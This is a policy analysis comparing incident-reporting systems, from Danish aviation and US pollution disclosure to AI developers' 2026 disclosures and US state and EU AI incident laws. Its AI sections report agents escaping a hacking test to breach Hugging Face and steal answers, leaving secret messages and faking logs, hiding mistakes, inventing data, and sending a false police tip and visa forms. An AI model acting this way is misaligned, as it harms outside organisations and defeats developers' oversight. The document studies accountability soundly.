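In 2000, Danish air traffic controllers were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together, because they feared punishment. Parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory and protected people who reported. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the system, drawing on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company.

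A controller or pilot who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined over the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report and revealing a reporter's identity are both punishable by a fine. At Naviair, reports go into a locked compartment that only investigators can open. Investigators may name a reporter to managers if the report reveals gross negligence, substance abuse or a lack of competence. A controller who lacks competence may have to retrain or even give up the job, though not as a punishment.

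The law also gives each party to an event a reason to report before the other does. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too.

In the first year, Naviair received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's summary of Nørbjerg's 2003 account. Reported cases of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. This increase of about threefold is more informative than the 65-fold increase in all reports. The 15 earlier reports were apparently all of this serious kind, so most of the overall increase came from smaller deviations and faults that nobody had reported before.

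Pilots could already report voluntarily before the new protection, so their figures make a fairer comparison. Their reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Across all of aviation, the regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24% of them on air traffic control.

Reporting clearly rose, but we can't tell from the figures how much of the rise was due to immunity. The same law introduced fines for failing to report, and Naviair briefed all its controllers and set up a new department to investigate their reports. A study could separate these effects only if some controllers had been required to report without being protected, or protected without being required to report.

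The figures also don't show that flying became safer. If the number of dangerous approaches between aircraft stayed the same, the threefold increase means that controllers were reporting about three times as large a share of them. Radar recordings could have provided an independent count, but the published accounts don't include one. The reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and Denmark's regulator and air traffic services took action. This is good evidence that the reports were useful, but it doesn't show how many accidents they prevented.

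### American companies that reported their own pollution

The best evidence linking self-reporting to better conduct comes from environmental law. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that reduces penalties for companies that discover, promptly disclose and correct a violation. A company that meets all the conditions avoids the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offence. The EPA can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, so confessing shouldn't let a company profit from an offence. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

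*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Both leniency and the fear of discovery therefore encouraged disclosure. Because the study compared facilities while the programme was running, it explains who came forward under the policy, but not how many more violations companies disclosed because of it.

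Their later paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that had disclosed violations. On average, these facilities went on to improve both their compliance with the law and their environmental performance, so they weren't just confessing to small problems to keep inspectors away from large ones. If they had been, the shift in enforcement could have been a serious mistake. Inspecting less often could by itself reduce the number of violations found, so the improvement in environmental performance is the more reassuring result.

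This is stronger evidence than Denmark's before-and-after figures because it includes a comparison with other facilities. But companies chose whether to disclose, so disclosure may be a sign of improvement rather than its cause. For example, a new manager who had already decided to clean up a plant might both report old violations and reduce pollution. This matters less to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, because a voluntary report is useful information either way.

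In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel also studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Companies were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Companies with a poor record were less likely to keep it. A regulator that relaxed its checks on every company that made such a promise would therefore check too little on those that most needed watching.

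### Incident reports in English hospitals

England's hospitals collected incident reports on a far larger scale, and regulators used them to assess hospital safety. Howell and colleagues (2015) tested that use in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* They analysed about 5.9 million reports from a decade of the national reporting system. About 70% described events that caused no harm, and 0.9% described severe harm or death.

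Howell and colleagues compared hospitals' reporting rates over one year with other signs of quality. Hospitals that reported more did not differ significantly in death rates or patient satisfaction, but they faced fewer legal claims per bed. The researchers concluded that regulators should not use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is, since a high rate may reflect candour as well as danger.

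Staff surveys offer some support for protecting people who report. In one study, reporting was higher in hospitals where more staff said that the hospital kept reports confidential and told them what it had done in response. The correlations were weak, from 0.17 to 0.26, so even the strongest accounts for less than 7% of the variation between hospitals. The study compared hospitals at a single time, so it can't show that confidentiality caused the extra reports. It also found no sign that extra reports made patients less likely to die.

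### Telling patients about medical errors in Michigan

In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors, a different approach from aviation's promise of immunity. It apologised and offered compensation when its own investigation found it at fault, and defended itself when it believed the care had been reasonable. Hospitals had long feared that such openness would bring many more lawsuits.

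*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) uses records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the years before and after the program's full implementation in 2003.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
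| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Average monthly liability costs also fell by about 59%. The feared surge in lawsuits did not happen, which matters because operators often cite fear of litigation as a reason for staying silent. But malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, and there was no comparison group, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the programme. The health system also employed its own doctors and ran its own insurer, which made it easier to agree on an apology than in a hospital where each doctor has a separate insurer.

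The study measured claims and costs, not whether staff reported more errors or whether fewer patients were harmed. Lawsuits might have fallen because care became safer, because patients felt the hospital had treated them honestly, or because patients accepted an early offer without learning what a court might have awarded. The results therefore support disclosure as a way to settle disputes, but provide little evidence about its effect on safety.

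### Southwest Airlines and the missed inspections

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects individuals. The FAA also had a Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program for companies, which reported directly to the regulator. An airline that found it had broken a rule could avoid a fine if it told the FAA promptly, stopped the violation at once and made a lasting correction. In 2007 the programme protected an airline even though it had not stopped the violation.

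A 2004 FAA directive required Southwest to repeatedly inspect parts of the fuselage on some of its older Boeing 737s for fatigue cracks, which can grow until part of the fuselage tears open in flight. The FAA later alleged that the airline had missed the inspections on 46 aircraft, which made nearly 60,000 flights between June 2006 and March 2007. Southwest discovered the lapse and disclosed it to the FAA on 15 March 2007. It then flew the same aircraft on another 1,451 flights, until 23 March. When mechanics inspected the planes, they found cracks in six of them.

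The FAA supervisor responsible for Southwest's maintenance knew about the overdue inspections. The supervisor encouraged the airline to use the disclosure programme, which would have let it avoid a penalty, then accepted the disclosure and let the planes fly. Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe "Bobby" Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected and eventually took their concerns to Congress. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's local office had become too close to the airline, whose manager for dealings with the FAA was a former inspector from that office.

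In March 2008, almost a year after the disclosure, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The company would probably have paid nothing without the two inspectors.

The passengers on those 1,451 flights were in more danger than if an inspector had discovered the lapse and grounded the planes. Until the disclosure, the airline might have missed the violation by mistake, but afterwards it continued knowingly, with a regulator's consent. On paper, the programme had still succeeded, because an airline had found and reported its own violation, and a count of disclosures would have risen by one.

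The FAA could have refused Southwest's disclosure under the written rules, because the airline had failed the condition that it stop the violation immediately. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* explains that the agency could withhold leniency, and even shut a company down, if a disclosure raised doubts about whether the company was qualified to operate. But the programme had no independent check on the official who decided whether a company had met the conditions. Gujarat's factory audits had a similar weakness, since nobody checked the auditors' readings.

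ASRS avoids this failure because NASA's analysts can't forgive an airline and aren't allowed to work for one. However, NASA also can't ground a plane. It can only pass on a warning and hope that someone acts. A scheme for companies needs a body that can stop dangerous conduct, and that body should be able to use a disclosure to do so even when it has agreed not to base a fine on it.

The FAA kept the programme and issued new guidance, *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program*, in April 2009. In 2011 it also adopted a rule that bars airlines, for two years, from using former FAA inspectors who oversaw them to represent them before the agency. The rule addresses the closeness between airlines and the FAA, though it can't prevent a supervisor who has never worked for an airline from being too lenient.

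### Public records and the reports that airports never see

People who report incidents also worry about who else will read their reports. In June 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on close calls in aviation, days after a Delta flight at Boston had to abandon its landing while another aircraft took off from an intersecting runway. According to AVweb, Senator Shelley Moore Capito asked whether the official figures included all near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not. Chris Sununu, head of the trade association Airlines for America, replied that the data existed but that there were thousands more near misses than the public heard about.

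Todd Hauptli, head of the American Association of Airport Executives, said that airports were not getting all the information they wanted from pilots and controllers. Airlines and others sometimes withhold safety information from airports because many are public bodies whose records journalists and lawyers can request. The airport is often the only party that can repaint a confusing marking, move a sign or retrain ground vehicle drivers, so if a report never reaches it, the problem may go unfixed.

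The association wants Congress to bar airports from disclosing safety programme data to anyone except certain FAA-certified operators. It has an interest in that exemption, and its testimony is weaker evidence than a count of withheld reports would be. Still, its concern about disclosure is consistent with Denmark's decision to exempt individual reports from its freedom of information law.

Along with that exemption, Denmark required its regulator to publish regular statistics, so people could see what kinds of problems pilots and controllers were reporting without learning who had made the mistakes. The broad ban that the American association proposes could also cover warnings that an airport had received and ignored, the records passengers would most need to see after an accident.

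## What followed when AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. AI developers had no confidential reporting system like aviation's, and the companies largely decided for themselves what to disclose and when. Governments then decided how to treat companies that had disclosed incidents, while other developers watched.

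### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the intruders as its own models. They had been taking a test of hacking skill with their usual safeguards reduced, and had broken in to get the test's answers from Hugging Face's database.

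OpenAI gave most of the dates only on 26 August, in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
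- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, told its supplier about the flaw the next day, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. The next day it connected the alert to the breach and told Hugging Face.

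OpenAI wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was accurate about the alert of 19 July, but OpenAI did not disclose in the statement that staff had seen warning signs eight weeks earlier, or that it had restarted the tests after finding a serious compromise. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

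AI executives soon demanded more details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the breach, saying the company was still investigating. Four days later, OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

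Cruise's first reports about its robotaxi also left out important facts, but Cruise's staff knew when they filed the reports that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The published dates don't show what the people who wrote OpenAI's July statement knew about the events of May. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July compromise didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. It had also labelled its first findings preliminary and promised a full report, which took 36 days.

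### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and had found three intrusions by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic told its testing partner, Irregular, and the three affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

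The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions. Unlike Hugging Face, they learned of them only because Anthropic went looking. Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. SecurityWeek dates that intrusion to January, about seven months before Anthropic discovered it.

Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main problem was a badly configured test. It also listed several differences from OpenAI's incidents, most of which favoured Anthropic. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blamed operational security but also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

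The July account had already described much of this behaviour, so the revision changed the explanation of the cause more than the description of what happened. A company that publishes six days after finding an incident will sometimes misjudge its cause. If authorities treated each correction as proof that the first account was dishonest, companies would have a reason to publish later and say less.

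### OpenAI's six cases

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases and introduced a process for raising safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The cases occurred during training or testing. In some, models hid mistakes or invented data, and in others they uploaded files to the internet without permission.

One case dated from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI discovered at least three cases on 25 May 2026, one on 9 July and one on 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It had therefore known of half the cases for 16 weeks before it published them.

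Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations can take longer, particularly when they involve other organisations.

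OpenAI will disclose an incident even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This resembles aviation's practice of collecting near-miss reports, but those are reviewed by NASA analysts who don't work for the airlines, while OpenAI's reviewers judge their own employer. The deadlines are also loosest for the cases that outsiders most need to hear about. A full public account may have to wait, but an organisation whose systems a model has entered can't protect itself until someone tells it. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, so a separate, shorter deadline for notifying victims would be feasible.

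### A false police tip and 20 visa forms

Anthropic meanwhile extended its search to less serious events, in which models had used real websites in ways the company did not intend. On 28 September it discovered that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached homicide investigators.

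Anthropic told the police about the incident on 7 October and said it would publish a report on Friday, 9 October. The police announced it first, "in the interests of full government transparency and accountability", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that, according to a department spokesman, all of them were incomplete and officials had processed none. Anthropic's own report mentioned government websites but didn't name the agencies or other organisations, because, it said, some of those affected had asked it not to. The police and the State Department supplied the names.

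The dates of the visa forms are uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) places 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, which cites The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. The department waited more than 13 months to hear about most of the forms if PJ Media's dates are right, or between about five weeks and about five months, depending on the form, if MeriTalk's are.

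The table covers the incidents that affected identifiable outside organisations, apart from the fourth intrusion.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When it told those affected | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, with the link made on 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the breach itself | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
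| Three intrusions by Claude models | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still to be reached | Anthropic on 30 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Philadelphia police, then Anthropic on 9 October |
| Visa forms | May and August, year disputed for August | Late September | 8 October | The press and the State Department, with a report from Anthropic on 9 October that named no agency |

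Each delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the event and the time it then took to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip and another nine to tell the police. It took up to about three months to notice the three intrusions and another three days to report them. The Philadelphia police combined the two periods when they called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, in a statement quoted by The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

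The nine days are easier to criticise, because Anthropic knew what had happened and whom to call. Penalising the 72 days is riskier. A better monitor would have caught the tip in July, and the public has an interest in companies building one. But if Anthropic had never searched its old records, the police would probably not have learned of the tip. A rule that measured lateness only from the date of the event would make a company that searches thoroughly look worse than one that doesn't search.

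### How American authorities responded

US federal policy changed within about a month. In early September, the White House's new framework for advanced models included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The main model in the Hugging Face breach was one such model. In late September, the heads of six technology companies signed voluntary safety standards, which President Trump called "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they committed to internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. Trump created that task force on 4 October.

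Five days later, on the day of Anthropic's report, the task force announced that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. It described the newly disclosed events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", while Anthropic said the events had minimal real-world impact. The officials said they would not tolerate late reports, but TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* notes that they named no penalties or means of enforcement.

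Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on 17 October that the task force he heads was considering compulsory reporting. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to subpoena third-party organisations later. If those organisations include outside evaluators, developers may become more reluctant to show them records, because the FTC could obtain anything the evaluators hold.

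Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

OpenAI also faced lawsuits. The Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued it over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". In October, eight state attorneys general sued the company for allegedly violating consumer protection laws. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* groups the states' case with other lawsuits over AI safety. The timing alone doesn't show that disclosure led to the states' suit, since consumer protection claims can concern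 many things besides a particular incident.

### How the European Commission responded

On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission privately before publishing their accounts, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were still receiving information and had not decided whether to follow up formally.

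On 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Others, which the Commission did not name at the time, received questions about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

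Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the Commission's panel of scientific experts on 9 October and later confirmed that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the office had asked both companies about incidents caused by their agents. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested.

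A request for information is an early step, not a finding of wrongdoing, but it is legally binding, and false or incomplete answers can bring a fine. Inadequate safeguards can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies later received formal questions despite a private briefing in July. A briefing should not automatically exempt a company from such questions, because a regulator that relied on briefings would know only what companies chose to tell it.

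### Developers that disclosed less

The Indian Express reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed cases of misbehaviour months after the events. In October Virkkunen referred to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that test models. But OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers she confirmed were under investigation, and the only ones named when the FTC confirmed its subpoenas.

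That difference looks like a penalty for openness, though other differences between the companies could also explain it. OpenAI's models had carried out the most serious known breach, and Anthropic's had entered four organisations' systems. Both companies also have some of the strongest models, which can do more damage. A regulator with limited staff could reasonably start with them even if every developer had been equally open. The FTC's later demands to people at other AI companies suggest that its interest was wider than its first subpoenas.

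Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that a search of that size is unusual among developers. If other developers have disclosed fewer incidents, that may be partly because they searched less, and nobody can tell how many they would find if they looked as hard.

Companies also often leave incidents out of their reports to investors, mentioning fewer than 2% of those that Allmendinger and colleagues checked. A developer that says little about incidents in its filings can therefore expect not to stand out.

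Outsiders sometimes add to what developers disclose. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, separately recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that appeared to be linked to OpenAI. Outsiders can discover such incidents only if a model leaves traces they can see, which is unlikely when it misbehaves inside its developer's own network.

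### Did the companies pay for candour?

On one reading, the authorities penalised honesty. Anthropic searched its records although no known victim had complained, found intrusions that the victims it contacted had missed, and published them. By the end of October it faced an FTC investigation, questions from Brussels and a public rebuke from the White House. A developer that had never searched would have avoided at least the rebuke. Anthropic could probably also have kept quiet about the police tip and the incomplete visa forms at little risk, since the spam filter had already discarded the tip and the State Department had set aside the forms.

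The same argument is much weaker for OpenAI. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and called in law enforcement. By the time the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI was therefore likely to be identified whether or not it came forward, and its admission the next day kept it from looking as though it had hidden the truth. It deserves credit for acting quickly at that point, but its disclosure is weak evidence of how developers behave when they could stay silent.

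On the other reading, the authorities were responding to harm, delay and incomplete accounts. The Philadelphia police objected to the delay, and the White House demanded prompt notice and repairs. Both responses would apply equally to a company that had been caught instead of disclosing the incident itself. The FTC's investigation began months before Anthropic's October report, so that report can't have caused it.

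The companies also stood to gain from appearing candid. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said that the breach involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Financial Express linked OpenAI's September disclosures to its delayed plan to sell shares to the public. Virkkunen suggested that some of the industry's warnings about AI's dangers could be marketing.

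That suspicion fits some disclosures better than others. Reporting a breach that took great skill makes the model look capable, but reporting that Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip, which ended up in a spam folder, does not. Anthropic may still have hoped to be admired for its honesty, but a company that cared only about its image would have had little reason to publish that case.

The second reading better explains the official response to OpenAI. For Anthropic the evidence is mixed, because its October disclosures were voluntary but late. But other developers may search less for incidents if they see that two companies published theirs and then received subpoenas, even if the FTC would have sent the subpoenas anyway. An authority that wants more reports therefore has to state what a company gains by disclosing incidents, and the White House's October statement offered no such benefit.

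Several kinds of evidence could separate the two readings:

- **Similar incidents that came to light differently.** The cases involving US government websites allow a rough comparison within one company, since OpenAI disclosed some and Transluce found another. If officials pursue the disclosed cases as hard as the discovered one, OpenAI gained nothing by coming forward.
- **Developers with similar incidents but different records of disclosure.** If the Commission asks Google DeepMind and Meta the same questions once it has comparable evidence about them, it is probably responding to the incidents. If it continues to question only the companies that published most, the first reading becomes more plausible.
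- **The grounds of any penalty.** A case built on late notice, missing facts or false claims about safeguards would punish poor conduct. One that treated a prompt and complete report as the main proof of an offence, and gave no credit for it, would punish disclosure.
- **What the companies do next.** OpenAI's deadlines of six and 12 business days make it possible to check whether its reports become slower. A fall in their number would mean little unless an auditor also knew how many transcripts the company had searched, and how thoroughly, before and after the subpoenas.

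The task force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations. Its proposals on reporting will show whether the administration intends to treat a developer that finds and reports its own incident differently from one that waits to be caught.

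## What do AI incident laws require, and how do they treat those who report?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could largely decide what to disclose because the law required little. California was the only American state with a reporting law for leading AI developers in effect, and its officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. New York and Illinois will require reports from 1 January 2027, but they use California's definition of an incident. All three states keep the reports from the public, but none protects developers from having their reports used against them.

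### The rules compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form in March 2026, when the governor signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July.

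All three apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can meet it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
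| What to report | Critical safety incidents | The same | The same | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to health, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
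| Maximum penalty for silence | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Public-records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Limit on use in enforcement | None | None | None | No immunity for reporters |
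| Employees who speak up | Specific protection | None in the act | Specific protection | General EU whistleblower law |

In each state, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In other cases, California's time limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" one until it finished investigating. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour limit starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying a conclusion.

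None of these time limits starts on the date of the event, so a developer that searches its old records and finds an incident from the previous year is not automatically late. This also means that a developer can avoid a deadline by never searching.

The American reports can be very short. They must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also ask whether the event involved internal use of a model. Companies that sign the EU code must report much more, according to the Future of Life Institute, including the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. They must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

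The state penalties are small compared with the cost of reporting. The operator in the earlier example faces a 20% chance of discovery, a $100 million loss if outsiders discover the incident, and a $30 million cost if it reports. Adding California's maximum fine raises the average cost of concealment from $20 million to $20.2 million, far too little to change the decision. The EU's maximum fine would be much larger, at €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in turnover.

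All three state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined for breaking that duty. A start-up that trained a very powerful model could hide an incident without risking a fine under these laws.

### Was the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident?

The state laws define a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

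1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

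A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

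Within weeks of the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied this definition to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The first three categories don't fit, because the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial harm. Only the fourth could apply, and it requires several conditions to all be met.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have just been using every available means to solve the task, and the public reports in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs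 is much closer to deception than stealing answers is.

The law's exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company, so the exception probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

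The last condition, increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible harm, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the condition concerns risk, not the harm already done. The agents had also evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. A cautious lawyer could have advised OpenAI to report, but there was also a respectable argument against it.

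California officials decided that the law did not require a report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The Attorney General, who alone can sue under the law, may still decide otherwise. He has announced an investigation into the breach.

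State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it that year, but since the breach they have called for strengthening SB 53.

The EU's rules are broader because their definition of a serious incident doesn't require a model to have deceived anyone. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI briefed the European Commission no later than the day after it linked its agents to the breach, before publishing its first statement. If that briefing counts as a report, OpenAI met the deadline. Lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers models still in testing.

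### How a count can stay at zero

A narrow legal definition adds another factor to the arithmetic of incident counts:

reports = real events × detection share × share that meets the definition × share of those reported

If almost no event meets the legal definition of an incident, the number of reports stays near zero even if the models are dangerous and the developer is honest. Suppose each event a developer notices has a 1% chance of qualifying. A developer that notices 80 events in a year and files every required report would still have about a 45% chance of filing none (0.99⁸⁰). A developer that notices only 40 because its monitoring is worse would have about a 67% chance.

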